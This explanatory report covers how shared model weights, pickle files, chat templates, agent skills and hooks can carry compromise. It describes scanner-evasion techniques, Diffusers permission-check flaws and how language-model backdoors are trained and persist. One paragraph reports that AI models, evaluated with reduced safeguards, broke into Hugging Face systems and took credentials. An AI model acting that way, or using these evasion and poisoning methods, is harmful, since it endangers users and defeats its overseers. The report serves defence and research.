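# How shared model weights, plugins and agent configurations can carry compromise between organisations

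## What changes hands when a model or agent is shared, and what is the recipient trusting?

Few organisations that use AI build all of it themselves. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine what text it produces. Training them from scratch costs more than most organisations can spend, so they take a model that someone else has trained and released, often adapt it, and run it on their own machines. They usually get it from a model hub, a shared website where anyone can download models and almost anyone can upload them. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2024) compared 15 hubs. The largest, Hugging Face, held 752,269 models and 174,226 datasets in July 2024, and the next largest held 41,346 models.

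People share parts of agents in the same way. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, such as searching files or running commands. Its users exchange plugins (add-ons that give the agent new tools or code), skills (folders of written instructions) and configuration files. An artefact is any file or bundle, including a model, that passes from one organisation to another. If somebody plants something harmful in an artefact, every copy made from it will contain it too.

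### A model repository, file by file

Suppose a small software company takes a general-purpose model, trains it further on insurance claims, and uploads the result to a hub. The further training makes it a fine-tuned model. An insurer wants it for drafting letters, and downloads a folder like this one:

| File | What it holds | When it takes effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights, split over several files, with an index | The learned numbers, and a list of which file holds which | Read on loading, used for every word of every reply |
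| Configuration | The model's dimensions, such as its number of layers and the size of its vocabulary | On loading |
| Tokenizer | The rules for cutting text into numbered pieces, called tokens | On each reply |
| Chat template | A short script that lays out a conversation as one continuous text | On each reply |
| Loading script | Python code for a model whose design the standard software lacks | On loading, if the user allows it |
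| Model card | A description, with instructions for people | When somebody follows it |

Downloading only copies these files to disk, and software acts on them when it loads them. Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used library, reads the configuration, builds a model of the right shape filled with random numbers, and then replaces those numbers with the trained weights. According to Hugging Face's *Loading models*, the library uses weights in the safetensors format whenever the repository has them. Safetensors files hold numbers and a description of those numbers. Older model files often use pickle, Python's general format for saving objects, and a pickle file can make the program that opens it run code.

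The loading script is code by design. Transformers runs it only if the user enables the `trust_remote_code` option. Hugging Face scans every repository for malware but still tells users to take extra care when enabling this option. It also suggests fixing the exact revision of the repository so that the code cannot change between loads. The rule for datasets was looser in 2024. According to Zhao and colleagues, a dataset's own loading script ran by default when a user loaded the dataset.

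Most users never see the chat template, which turns a conversation into the single string of tokens that a language model receives and continues. The template combines the operator's instructions, the user's messages and the model's earlier answers, and adds markers to show where each begins. Hugging Face's *Advanced Usage and Customizing Your Chat Templates* places it with the tokenizer. The markers differ between models, and Hugging Face's *Chat templates* gives the example of two models fine-tuned from the same base, each of which would do drastically worse with the other's markers. Since the template runs before every reply, whoever writes it can influence every conversation.

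No program executes the model card. But a person may well copy an installation command out of it.

### What an agent takes in

A skill is easier to inspect. The common format defined in Agent Skills' *Specification* is a folder with one required file, which contains a name and description followed by instructions in any format. Optional subfolders hold scripts for the agent to run, reference documents, and resources such as templates and images. At start-up, the agent reads only the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill. It reads the full instructions once it decides that a task calls for the skill, and opens the scripts and other files only as needed. The opening section of the required file can also list pre-approved tools for the skill to use, though this feature is experimental and support varies between agents.

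An agent's project settings often travel with a team's source code. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a settings file stored with the project gives everyone who copies it the same permissions, plugins and hooks. Anthropic defines hooks as shell commands and other actions that run automatically at set points in a session. Other project files contain standing instructions for the model and a list of tool servers, which are programs that offer the agent extra tools through a shared standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

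Among these settings, rules that let the agent act without asking apply to a team member only after that person has marked the folder as trusted, whereas rules that restrict the agent apply immediately. Anthropic warns that malicious hook code can send out a user's data, and tells users to review hooks before registering them. A newcomer who trusts a project folder is therefore trusting several files at once, and may well not have opened any of them.

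### Code, learned behaviour and instructions

Something harmful in an artefact can work in three quite different ways.

A shared model or agent can include code that runs on the recipient's machine, even if the model never generates any output. The code can be in a pickle file, a loading script, a script inside a skill or a hook. It typically has the permissions of the person who started the program, so it can read that person's files and open network connections.

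A compromise can be a behaviour that the model's weights have learned. If someone trains a model to approve any claim that mentions a certain phrase, the training slightly changes the numbers in the weights but adds no code. A planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input appears is called a backdoor. It does harm through the model's output, as bad advice in a chat window or bad actions by an agent.

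A shared model or agent can also carry compromise in text that the model reads and follows, such as the instructions in a skill or a sentence that a chat template inserts into the conversation. The weights may be sound in this case. The model follows instructions, as it was trained to do, and cannot reliably determine who was entitled to give them.

A recipient who checks one of these learns little about the other two. Zhao and colleagues rated 15 model formats by whether they can carry code, and as of 2024 they knew of no way to inject code into safetensors or into GGUF, a single-file format popular for running models locally. That result covers only code, and a safetensors file can still hold the weights of a backdoored model, while a GGUF file usually contains a chat template. The three can also combine, as when a skill's instructions direct an agent to run the script that comes with them.

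Many faults are accidental. A template with the wrong markers, or with the same marker twice, makes a good model perform badly. Hugging Face notes that if the marker that opens the model's answer is missing, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. An insurer whose model produces garbled letters cannot tell from the letters alone whether someone sabotaged the model or packaged it carelessly.

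### From the base model to the insurer

More parties may handle the claims model than the insurer realises. A publisher trains and releases the base model. The software company fine-tunes it and publishes either a full set of new weights or an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the base model's behaviour when attached to it. Someone else then quantises the result, storing the weights at lower precision (for example, four bits each instead of sixteen) so that the model needs less memory, and uploads the smaller file under their own account. The hub stores it, the insurer's IT department copies it to an internal mirror, and an employee loads it from there. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, a 2025 paper on checking models as they load, reports that some production models have dozens of contributing parties.

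The publisher and the fine-tuner set the weights, so either can plant a behaviour deliberately or introduce one unknowingly through bad training data. The quantiser rewrites most of the weights and packs the tokenizer and template into the new file. The hub and the mirror can replace the whole package, though they have no reason to change it. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) adds that the file could also be altered in transit or in the user's own storage.

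A company mirror gives staff a single place to download models from, but it also copies whatever the hub holds, including malicious files. Zhao and colleagues ran their scanner for over three months on the Hugging Face mirror at Ant Group, a financial technology company where some of them work. The scanner identified 91 malicious models among more than 705,000, along with 9 malicious dataset scripts.

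Provenance records are weakest at quantisation. Publishers who sign their models sign the full-precision weights, but people who run models locally typically use a quantised file made by someone else, and no signature connects the two. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, Liu and Tsai (2026) took the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 were usable, and checked whether an outsider could recreate the published file bit for bit from what its maker had recorded. This was not possible for any of the 198. GGUF has no field for the compiler and processor settings that affect the result, and no model card gave them in full.

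A recipient who finds that a quantised file differs from a fresh rebuild learns very little about whether anyone tampered with the file. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight files from four repositories, and once they had worked out the missing settings, seven matched exactly on one common type of processor. For another model, four rebuilds on two kinds of machine gave three different files, all made without tampering and none identical to the published one. The differences came mostly from rounding. Compilers combine multiplications and additions in different ways, and a tiny difference in the result can move a stored value from one level to the next. Liu and Tsai measured the effect on quality in only one configuration, where it was too small to distinguish from zero.

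### Where the comparison with software packages breaks down

Ordinary software has faced similar risks for decades. In *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) compare the supply chains for software and models, which match up to a point. Programmers write source code, often relying on other people's components, a build process turns it into a package, and a registry distributes the package. For models, training replaces the build, the hub replaces the registry, and training data is one of the components that come from other people. Each of the eight points where an attacker can interfere with a software package has a counterpart for a model, from an unauthorised change to the source to a break-in at the hub. Researchers had already studied attacks through training data at length, but Meiklejohn and colleagues argue that the attack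 surface is much wider, with some real attacks already on record.

A shared model is much harder than software to check against its source. With software, an independent party can compile the same source again and compare the bytes. In continuous tests, over 96% of packages in Debian, a large free operating system, come out identical, and Liu and Tsai cite this figure as a standard that models fall short of. Training is far harder to repeat because it involves random processes and depends on datasets that the publisher may not release. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* also cites hardware-specific optimisations as an obstacle. Training is expensive too, so few recipients could afford to repeat it. Quantisation is a much smaller job, but the records needed to repeat it are missing.

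Reading the source code also helps less with a model than with an ordinary program. A competent reviewer can tell from a program's source code what it will do, but a model's training code shows how the model learned without showing what it learned.

### Where an attacker can stand

The insurer is relying on every party in the chain to be honest and to keep its accounts and machines secure. An attacker needs only one of these positions:

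- The publisher, who can release something harmful under its own name, or employ someone who does. Gan and Ghodsi cite an intern who sabotaged internal models at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company.
- An impersonator, who picks a name that resembles a respected one. Zhao and colleagues also describe attackers registering names that a known organisation has abandoned, so that people who still trust the old name receive the attacker's files.
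- A thief of a publisher's account. A leaked access token, which works much like a password, is enough to upload files under the real name.
- An intruder at the hub or the company mirror, who swaps files after an honest publisher has uploaded them. Someone able to intercept the download can do the same in transit.
- A handler of the media. Where a network has no outside connection, somebody has to carry the model in on a drive, and anyone who holds the drive on the way can change what is on it.

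### Hash, signature and provenance

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same one. If the insurer knows the right hash for the claims model, it can compare that with the hash of its own copy. Knowing the right hash is difficult because an intruder who replaces a file on the hub can usually also replace the hash printed next to it. Hashing also takes time. Gan and Ghodsi report up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which has about 1.6 billion parameters and is small by current standards. The delay matters because they want users to repeat the check, ideally before every use, in case an insider alters a file that has already passed.

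A signature on a file's hash is cryptographic proof that the holder of a particular key or identity vouched for that exact file. An intruder at the hub or a courier with a drive cannot produce the publisher's signature, so a recipient who checks it will notice if either has swapped the file. But a dishonest publisher can sign a harmful file, and so can a thief who controls the signing identity. The signature also protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, a 2026 paper on such attacks, describes a common practice of signing the weights or the packaged program while treating templates and configuration files as freely editable. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it at the time of use would have stopped the attack tested in the paper.

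Provenance is a record of where an artefact came from and how it was made. For the claims model, it would name the base model, the fine-tuning data, the quantisation software and its settings, and the people responsible for each step. An attestation is a statement about one of these steps, signed by a person responsible for it. Such records would let the insurer trace the file back through the chain, and would help it find other affected copies if one link turned out to be bad. They remain statements by interested parties unless someone can repeat the step or observe it independently. Even an accurate record can describe a harmful model, for instance if it lists a dataset that nobody knew was poisoned.

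## How can loading a model file run someone else's code, and do safer formats and scanners stop it?

A pickle file or Python files in a model's repository can carry code that runs when a program loads the model.

### A pickle file is a list of instructions

A Python program keeps its data in memory as objects, such as lists, dates, tables of numbers or entire models. To save an object with pickle, Python writes instructions for rebuilding it. These instructions are for a virtual machine that comes with Python, a very simple computer simulated in software. The machine keeps items in a pile called a stack, and each instruction adds something to the stack, removes something from it or combines what is there.

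A file that stores a list of the numbers 3 and 5 comes down to four steps:

1. Put an empty list on the pile.
2. Put 3 on the pile, then 5.
3. Take the two numbers off and add them to the list.
4. Stop, and hand the top item to the program that opened the file.

These steps are harmless. But machine learning libraries define their own kinds of object, which pickle has no built-in instructions for building. So each kind of object can supply a recipe, made up of a function and the inputs to call it with. When a program saves the object, Python writes the function's name and the inputs into the file. When another program loads the file, the pickle machine imports the named function, calls it with those inputs, and puts the result on the pile. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a table of weights whose recipe calls a function that reads the numbers from a separate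 file.

Pickle has no fixed list of functions that a file may name, because anyone can write a library with new kinds of object. The file's author can name any function that Python can find on the recipient's computer, even one that has nothing to do with building objects. Pickle will import and call that function when the recipient loads the file.

Suppose a file contains instructions for the pickle machine to import Python's print function, put the text "Hello" on the pile, call the function with that text, and stop. Loading this file displays "Hello" on the screen before the program has received anything from the file. The pickle machine can also call Python functions that run operating-system commands. A malicious file can make such a call and then build a working model, so a model that works is no evidence that loading it was safe.

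Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about this back to 2011. PyTorch, the main library for building models, nevertheless made pickle its official format in 2018, according to *The Art of Hide and Seek* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2025). Pickle suited developers because it is compact and can store almost anything. A PyTorch model file is usually a zip archive containing a pickle file, which people may never notice when they load the model with a single short command.

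Researchers have found pickle models on Hugging Face that collected details of the user's computer, stole credentials, or opened a connection through which an outsider could send commands. Kellas and colleagues state that almost all malicious models on the hub use pickle. MalHug, the scanner that Zhao and colleagues ran at Ant Group, found 91 malicious models. *ShadowPickle* (Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun, 2026) counts 64 of them as pickle or PyTorch files, a smaller share than Kellas and colleagues report. Some other formats, including TorchScript and H5, can also carry code that runs on loading.

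### Python code in the repository

Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for models that generate images, video and audio, can import Python code from a model's repository, as Transformers can. Each repository has a configuration file that lists the model's components and names the Python class for each. These classes are normally part of Diffusers, but if the configuration names a class in the repository's own files, the loader imports that file, and importing a Python file runs it.

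Diffusers has the same safeguard as Transformers. Unless the user has enabled `trust_remote_code`, loading should stop with an error message that names the custom file and invites the user to inspect it. In 2026, researchers disclosed three flaws that let the custom code run anyway. Zaban and Shani (2026) found two of them and explain the cause in *FaceHugger*. They work for Zafran, a security company that sells vulnerability management.

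Diffusers loaded a model in two stages. The download stage fetched the repository, read the configuration, and checked whether the model needed custom code and whether the user had allowed it. The loading stage then read the configuration again from the downloaded copy to work out which file to import, and imported it. This stage didn't check for permission, so if it found custom code that the download stage had missed, it ran that code whether or not the user had allowed it.

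| Flaw | Severity (out of 10) | How the check and the load came apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-44827 | 8.8 | The two stages used different rules to work out a file name, so the loader could pick up a custom file that the check had not recognised |
| CVE-2026-45804 | 7.5 | The library fetched the configuration and the remaining files in separate requests, and the repository could change in between |
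| CVE-2026-44513 | 8.8 | The check examined the wrong repository if the code came from a second one, and did not run at all if the model was already in a local folder |

The flaw with the lowest score is the only one that depends on precise timing. Zaban and Shani measured a gap of about 0.3 seconds, and the flaw affects only fresh downloads. An attacker might catch a few of the many users who download a popular model, but could not easily target a particular one. OSV's *CVE-2026-45804* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, therefore rates the attack as highly complex.

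The local-folder case probably matters more to careful organisations. If staff bring a model in on a drive, or copy it to a shared disk after it is approved, they load it from a local folder, where the safeguard did not protect them.

Diffusers 0.38.0, released around the end of April 2026, fixed all three flaws. According to OSV's *GHSA-98h9-4798-4q5v* (2026), the permission check is now in the function that every load of custom code must go through, wherever the code comes from. Older copies remain exposed until someone updates them, and The Hacker News reports more than 8.1 million downloads of the library in July 2026 alone. Zaban and Shani do not report any attack that used the flaws.

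They also found a related weakness in Transformers, which Hugging Face has acknowledged. It affects users who have already enabled `trust_remote_code`. If a repository's owner changes it after Transformers reads the configuration but before it fetches the code, some loading routes fetch the newer code. Transformers prints a warning but still runs it. Specifying an exact revision, as Hugging Face advises, avoids this.

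Datasets can also let an attacker run code. In July 2026 an intruder used a malicious dataset to do this on a machine in Hugging Face's data-processing system, then took credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later attributed the intrusion to its own models, which it had been evaluating with reduced safeguards. Zaban and Shani, who describe the incident, also report that Hugging Face found no evidence of changes to public models or datasets.

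### Scanning a file before loading it

A scanner can read the instructions in a pickle file without running them and list the functions that the file would import. It then checks these against a deny-list of dangerous functions, an allow-list of safe ones, or both. ModelScan, an open-source scanner, uses a deny-list and raises an alarm if a function is on it. Fickling, from the security company Trail of Bits, uses an allow-list and raises an alarm if a function is not on it. PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, combines the two and leaves the user to judge any function that is on neither list.

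Scanning works only if the scanner reads the file in the same way as the loader. In February 2025, ReversingLabs, a security company that sells a competitor to the scanner PickleScan, described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the scanner and the loader read differently, a technique it named nullifAI. Each file began with instructions that connected to an outside address and gave whoever was there control of the computer, but the file was broken further on. PickleScan checked that a file was valid before looking for dangerous functions, so it reported an error and missed the malicious instructions. The loader carries out each instruction as it reads it, so the harmful code had already run by the time the loader reached the fault.

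ReversingLabs reported the models on 20 January 2025. Hugging Face removed them within 24 hours and changed PickleScan to detect threats in broken files. The damage was probably small. ReversingLabs thought the models looked like a test of a new method, and PyTorch's standard loading command could not open them as packaged.

Liu and colleagues then looked systematically for such gaps in PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's online version of PickleScan, and an online service from the security company Protect AI.

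The scanners often never reached the pickle data. Machine learning frameworks pack pickle files into archives and compressed formats, sometimes one inside another, and they still open old formats that they no longer produce. Liu and colleagues found 22 routes from a model file to the pickle machine across five frameworks. For each route they made a test file containing the same notorious function, which any scanner that reached the instructions should recognise. All four scanners missed it on 19 of the 22 routes. Protect AI's service did best, but it handled only three routes, some of them incompletely.

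Attackers can also exploit some of the scanners' own errors. Liu and colleagues identified nine faults that a crafted file could trigger to make a scanner stop early, and seven of them worked against all four scanners.

The lists were also far from complete. Many functions in Python's standard library and in popular packages will run a command or write a file for the caller, though their names don't suggest it. Liu and colleagues collected 133 functions attackers could use, mostly through an automated search that combined program analysis with a language model. Protect AI's service missed 89% of them, and the other scanners missed nearly all.

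More engineering can close the gaps in unpacking and error handling, but Liu and colleagues are less hopeful about deny-lists and allow-lists. A deny-list is always incomplete, because every package brings functions that the list's maintainers have not considered. An allow-list covering all the libraries that models depend on would need constant revision, and a short one flags functions that harmless models need. Hugging Face's compromise leaves users to judge the unknown cases, which most lack the expertise to do. After seeing enough warnings about harmless models, people may well stop reading them.

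The software makers' replies show why the gaps persist. Protect AI updated its service and paid a $6,000 bounty. The team behind Keras, another framework, closed one of the routes. The developers of TorchServe, which runs PyTorch models on servers, considered the route in their software an intended feature. NVIDIA fixed one route in its NeMo toolkit but put off another, to be reviewed a year later, because removing it would have made the application unusable.

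### Loaders that refuse unfamiliar functions

A restricted loader applies an allow-list as it loads the file and refuses to call any function that is not on the list. Because the check happens during loading, it does not depend on predicting how another program will read the file. PyTorch introduced such a mode, called weights-only loading, in late 2022 and has used it by default since version 2.6. Its allow-list covers a small set of functions, mostly PyTorch's own.

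Many harmless models need functions that weights-only loading forbids. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories whose models came only in pickle format. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one file needed such a function. Those repositories were downloaded 79.6 million times in a single month. The forbidden functions often came from well-known packages such as NumPy.

When PyTorch's default protection stops a library's models from loading, the library's maintainers tend to turn it off. Flair, a text-analysis library, and NeMo both do this in their own loading commands. Their users may wrongly believe that the default protects them. They have to rely on scanners instead, and Hugging Face's scanner warns of suspicious imports in a Flair model with over a million downloads. Kellas and colleagues established that the model was harmless by checking its operations and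 then the library's source code, which few users would do.

Their own tool, PickleBall, makes a separate allow-list for each library. It starts from the kind of model object the library is meant to load, then analyses the source code to find which other objects this one can contain and which functions rebuild them. It produces one list of functions that a file may import and a much shorter list of functions that it may call, with 1,186 and 62 entries respectively for flair. If a file tries to import or call anything else, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if something tries to use it. Harmless models can therefore load even if they contain leftover training records that aren't needed to run them.

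To test PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues gathered 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious ones. Of the malicious models, 82 had been found earlier on Hugging Face, and the team made the other two to get past existing scanners. They compared PickleBall with weights-only loading, ModelScan and ModelTracer, a scanner that loads the file and monitors what it does.

Both restricted loaders stopped all 84 malicious models. PickleBall loaded 201 of the harmless ones (79.8%) and weights-only loading 157 (62.3%). ModelScan missed nine malicious models. Five used functions that were not on its list, three fetched further harmful content while loading, and ModelScan stopped reading one too soon. According to the results table, it also flagged 16 harmless models, though the paper's text reports no false alarms. ModelTracer flagged no harmless models but missed 40 malicious ones. It flags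 a file that starts another program, opens a network connection or changes a file's permissions, but does not flag ordinary reading and writing of files.

A typical user should not expect weights-only loading to refuse 37.7% of harmless models, because Kellas and colleagues deliberately picked libraries that define their own model classes, the kind PickleBall is meant for. All 95 refusals came from four of the 16 libraries. Similarly, 44 of the 51 models that PickleBall could not load belong to two versions of YOLO, a family of image-recognition models. Kellas and colleagues attribute most of these failures to files that use inconsistent names for the same component.

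PickleBall takes a median of 14 seconds to analyse a library and adds under 2% to loading time. It is not yet fully automatic, as five of the 16 libraries needed manual changes to their source code before the analysis would work. An attacker who knew which functions it permits might also find a harmful way to combine them, though Kellas and colleagues know of no attack that does this.

### When the allowed name has different code behind it

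Pradhan and colleagues found another weakness in allow-lists. The lists identify trusted components by name, but the code that runs under a name depends on what is installed on the recipient's computer. If the recipient has installed a package that replaces a trusted component, a model file can call the replacement under the approved name.

Pradhan and colleagues built 3,000 malicious models. Of these, 1,000 called a replaced component, 1,000 relied on an obscure public package that can run commands, and 1,000 relied on an extra code file supplied with the model. They then ran these and 3,000 harmless models through five open-source tools. PickleScan and ModelScan flagged none of the malicious models. Fickling flagged all of them, but also 2,834 of the harmless ones. ModelTracer caught 2,681 malicious models with no false alarms. Weights-only loading blocked every model that relied on an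 obscure package or an extra file, but only 39 of the 1,000 that called a replaced component. Pradhan and colleagues believe the replaced-component attack is the first to get past weights-only loading.

The team also uploaded a few samples to model-sharing sites. On Hugging Face, only PickleScan marked any as suspicious. These were the models that used an obscure package or an extra file, and PickleScan flagged them because it did not recognise their imports. None of the site's five scanners flagged the replaced component. ModelScope and GitHub have no scanner for models, and OpenCSG's scanner did not process the upload.

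The victim must first install the attacker's package or download the extra file, and in two of the three variants must also switch off weights-only loading. A hostile package can do harm once installed, even without the model file. But model cards often tell users to install packages, and some respectable libraries need weights-only loading switched off, so such instructions would not look strange. A recipient who checks the model file but not the packages listed on the model card will run code that they haven't checked.

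### Judging how a function is used

The same function can be essential in one file and harmful in another. Python's `getattr`, for example, fetches a named part of an object. Many YOLO models use it to fetch a piece of their own detection module, but an attacker could use it to fetch something dangerous. A tool that checks only function names has to flag both files or neither.

*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that also considers what a file does with each function. The scanner opens the model with the proper framework, so it finds the pickle data wherever the framework would. It then works through the instructions without performing the risky ones, and records what each would have imported, called or changed. Discarding routine steps cuts the record from an average of 2,995 steps to 404. A language model then judges whether the remaining steps look like the normal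 rebuilding of a model.

Qin and colleagues tested it on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The table below shows their results beside those of Kellas and colleagues and Pradhan and colleagues. Each cell gives the share of malicious models that the tool missed, then the share of harmless models that it wrongly flagged or refused.

| Tool | Kellas and colleagues | Pradhan and colleagues | Qin and colleagues |
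| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModelScan | 10.7% / 6.3% | 100% / 0% | 8.4% / 4.9% |
| PickleScan | not tested | 100% / 0% | 0% / 28.7% |
| Fickling | not tested | 0% / 94.5% | 1.2% / 99.5% |
| ModelTracer | 47.6% / 0% | 10.6% / 0% | not tested |
| Weights-only loading | 0% / 37.7% | 32.0% / 1.8% | not tested |
| PickleBall | 0% / 20.2% | not tested | not tested |
| DITTO | not tested | not tested | 0% / 0.7% |

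Qin and colleagues counted only the files that each scanner could process. DITTO processed every file, while ModelScan failed on about a fifth.

The same tool can score very differently from one column to the next, mostly because the teams chose different files. Pradhan and colleagues used harmless models that Hugging Face's scanners had already passed. PickleScan is one of those scanners, so it could hardly have raised many false alarms. They also used text-generation models, which seem to suit weights-only loading better than the libraries that Kellas and colleagues picked. Qin and colleagues instead included files known to cause trouble, among them 21 harmless models that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe. Such files make existing scanners look worse than they would on typical downloads.

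The malicious models in the first and last columns are largely the same, since 83 of the 92 came from the PickleBall collection. (Qin and colleagues removed one model from that collection's malicious set after running it in isolation and finding it harmless.) DITTO therefore achieved its perfect detection rate mainly on attacks that researchers already knew about. DITTO also caught two attacks that ModelScan missed. Qin and colleagues devised both, and in each the function that a file calls depends on changes the file made earlier in loading.

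DITTO's verdict also depends on which language model it uses. The figures in the table come from DeepSeek-V4-Flash. When Qin and colleagues substituted GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious models, mostly demonstrations that ran a command without doing real damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes. DITTO raised 20 false alarms over three runs with the default model, and in seven of them the model labelled the file malicious even though its reasoning had concluded that the file was harmless. An attacker might also plant text in a file to make the language model label it harmless. This failed in one preliminary test, but Qin and colleagues accept that a more skilful attempt could succeed.

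DITTO takes about four seconds per model, while its rivals take a quarter of a second or less. The difference hardly matters to a company checking a handful of models. DITTO also keeps the recorded steps, so a person can look up why it flagged a file, whereas PickleScan and ModelScan report only that they found a dangerous import.

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Safetensors avoids most of these difficulties because its files contain no instructions to restrict or scan and cannot name a function. Hugging Face released the format in September 2022, and Kellas and colleagues consider it secure following independent audits. When a model is available in several formats, choosing safetensors is the recipient's simplest defence against code hidden in weights.

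Pickle is still in use, however. In the newest measurement, Qin and colleagues examined 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, each with more than 1,000 downloads a month, and found pickle models in 929 of them (9.3%). The publishers of these models include OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM, and the most popular model has 7.2 million downloads a month.

Kellas and colleagues found pickle in 44.9% of popular repositories in March 2025. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 9% Qin and colleagues found little more than a year later, because it covers popular repositories of any age, while theirs covers only new ones. New models do seem to use pickle much less often, but many older ones are still heavily used. In the 2025 count, repositories that offered only pickle had over 400 million downloads a month.

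Converting an old model to safetensors requires loading the pickle file, which should be done on an isolated machine or with a restricted loader. Publishers often leave the pickle version in the repository afterwards for older software. Pickle can also reappear in later versions of a model. Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 were all released in safetensors, but Kellas and colleagues found fine-tuned versions of each with an extra pickle file that recorded the training settings. An insurer that rules out pickle should therefore check every file in the repository, including the small ones.

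Safetensors also does not make the rest of the repository safe. A safetensors model can come with a Python loading script, a configuration file that names custom code, or a list of packages to install. The Diffusers flaws did not depend on the format of the weights. The format also does not protect against a hostile chat template or a backdoor in the weights.

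## How can weights that contain no code carry a hidden fault?

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a model's weights with the same training software that an honest developer uses. The input that sets off the backdoor is called its trigger.

### Two goals in one training run

Training software calculates a number called the loss, which measures how far a model's output is from the output the trainer wants. For a language model, the loss on one example is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the wanted text. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The software adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce the average loss.

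An honest fine-tuner of the claims model would use insurance claims paired with correct decisions. An attacker also includes claims that contain an unusual phrase, all paired with the decision "approve", and trains the model to make this sum as small as possible:

total loss = clean loss + λ × backdoor loss

The clean loss is the average loss on ordinary claims. Keeping it low makes the model useful and discourages it from approving bad claims when the phrase is missing. The backdoor loss is the average loss on claims with the phrase, and it is low only if the model approves them. The attacker chooses λ, which sets how much the backdoor loss counts relative to the clean loss. Training adds no backdoor if λ is zero, but if λ is very high, the model may make more mistakes on ordinary claims, and people may notice. Attackers often mix both kinds of example into one training set instead, and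 the share of poisoned examples then has the same effect as λ.

The two goals need not conflict, because they apply to different inputs. A backdoored model can therefore score as well as a clean one on an ordinary accuracy test.

Gu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2017 with BadNets, a backdoored image classifier that an attacker could distribute and trigger later. Other researchers later planted backdoors in language models. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues tested whether such backdoors survive safety training. They trained models to misbehave, for instance by writing code with security holes, when the prompt contained a cue such as a particular year. The behaviour survived further fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training, in which trainers provoke bad behaviour to train it away. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*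 (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) says adversarial training may have taught the models to recognise their triggers better.

### How many poisoned examples it takes

Whoever trains a model can use as many poisoned examples as they like, but an outsider who can only add text to the training data, for instance by posting it on public websites, is limited to fewer.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an outsider needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents to attack a large model as a small one. Researchers had assumed that the attacker would need a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model means an enormous amount of text. The team trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and tried to make them produce gibberish after a trigger.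 The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

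Producing gibberish is easy to learn, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a harder case in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned only the initial training data, trained the models into agents through three stages of clean training, and checked whether the agents would download and run an attacker's program.

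With 0.1% of the data poisoned, an agent with four billion parameters ran the attacker's command on 92.7% of test prompts when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path in the user's request, but on only 10.5% when it was a rare string of symbols in accompanying text. Both figures count a prompt if any of 32 attempts worked, so they overstate the risk of a single use. The poisoned models almost never issued the command without the trigger, and did as well as unpoisoned ones on ordinary tasks.

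Hu and colleagues also reduced the poison to 2,500 documents, using the rare string. In a single training run, the agent then ran the command on only 1.4% of prompts. Souly and colleagues needed a tenth as many documents, so their figure of 250 is not a general threshold. The two experiments differ in both the behaviour and the training that followed, so it is unclear from these results which difference made the attack harder.

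Model size may also matter. At the 0.1% rate with the file-path trigger, success rose from 13.1% at 0.6 billion parameters to 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. Hu and colleagues expect larger models to be at least as vulnerable, but lacked the resources to test this.

### What later training leaves behind

The insurer might hope that its own fine-tuning would remove anything harmful from the model it downloaded. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, tested this with programming agents. They trained three models to send a file of credentials to an outsider when a certain comment appeared in a piece of code. Then, as an unsuspecting developer might, they fine-tuned each model on clean examples and afterwards applied reinforcement learning.

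The table gives the attack success rate, which is how often the model produces the attacker's output when the trigger is present. This rate was 100% for the basic backdoor before the developer's training. The last two columns are for a version that Zhan and colleagues strengthened before handing it over.

| Model size (parameters) | Basic, after fine-tuning | Basic, after reinforcement learning | Strengthened, after fine-tuning | Strengthened, after reinforcement learning |
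| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 billion | 8% | 7% | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | 20% | 20% | 74% | 76% |
| 30 billion | 7% | 8% | 37% | 36% |

Fine-tuning did most of the cleaning, and reinforcement learning left the remainder almost untouched. Zhan and colleagues explain the first effect with an approximation for one small step of clean training:

backdoor loss after ≈ backdoor loss before − step size × overlap

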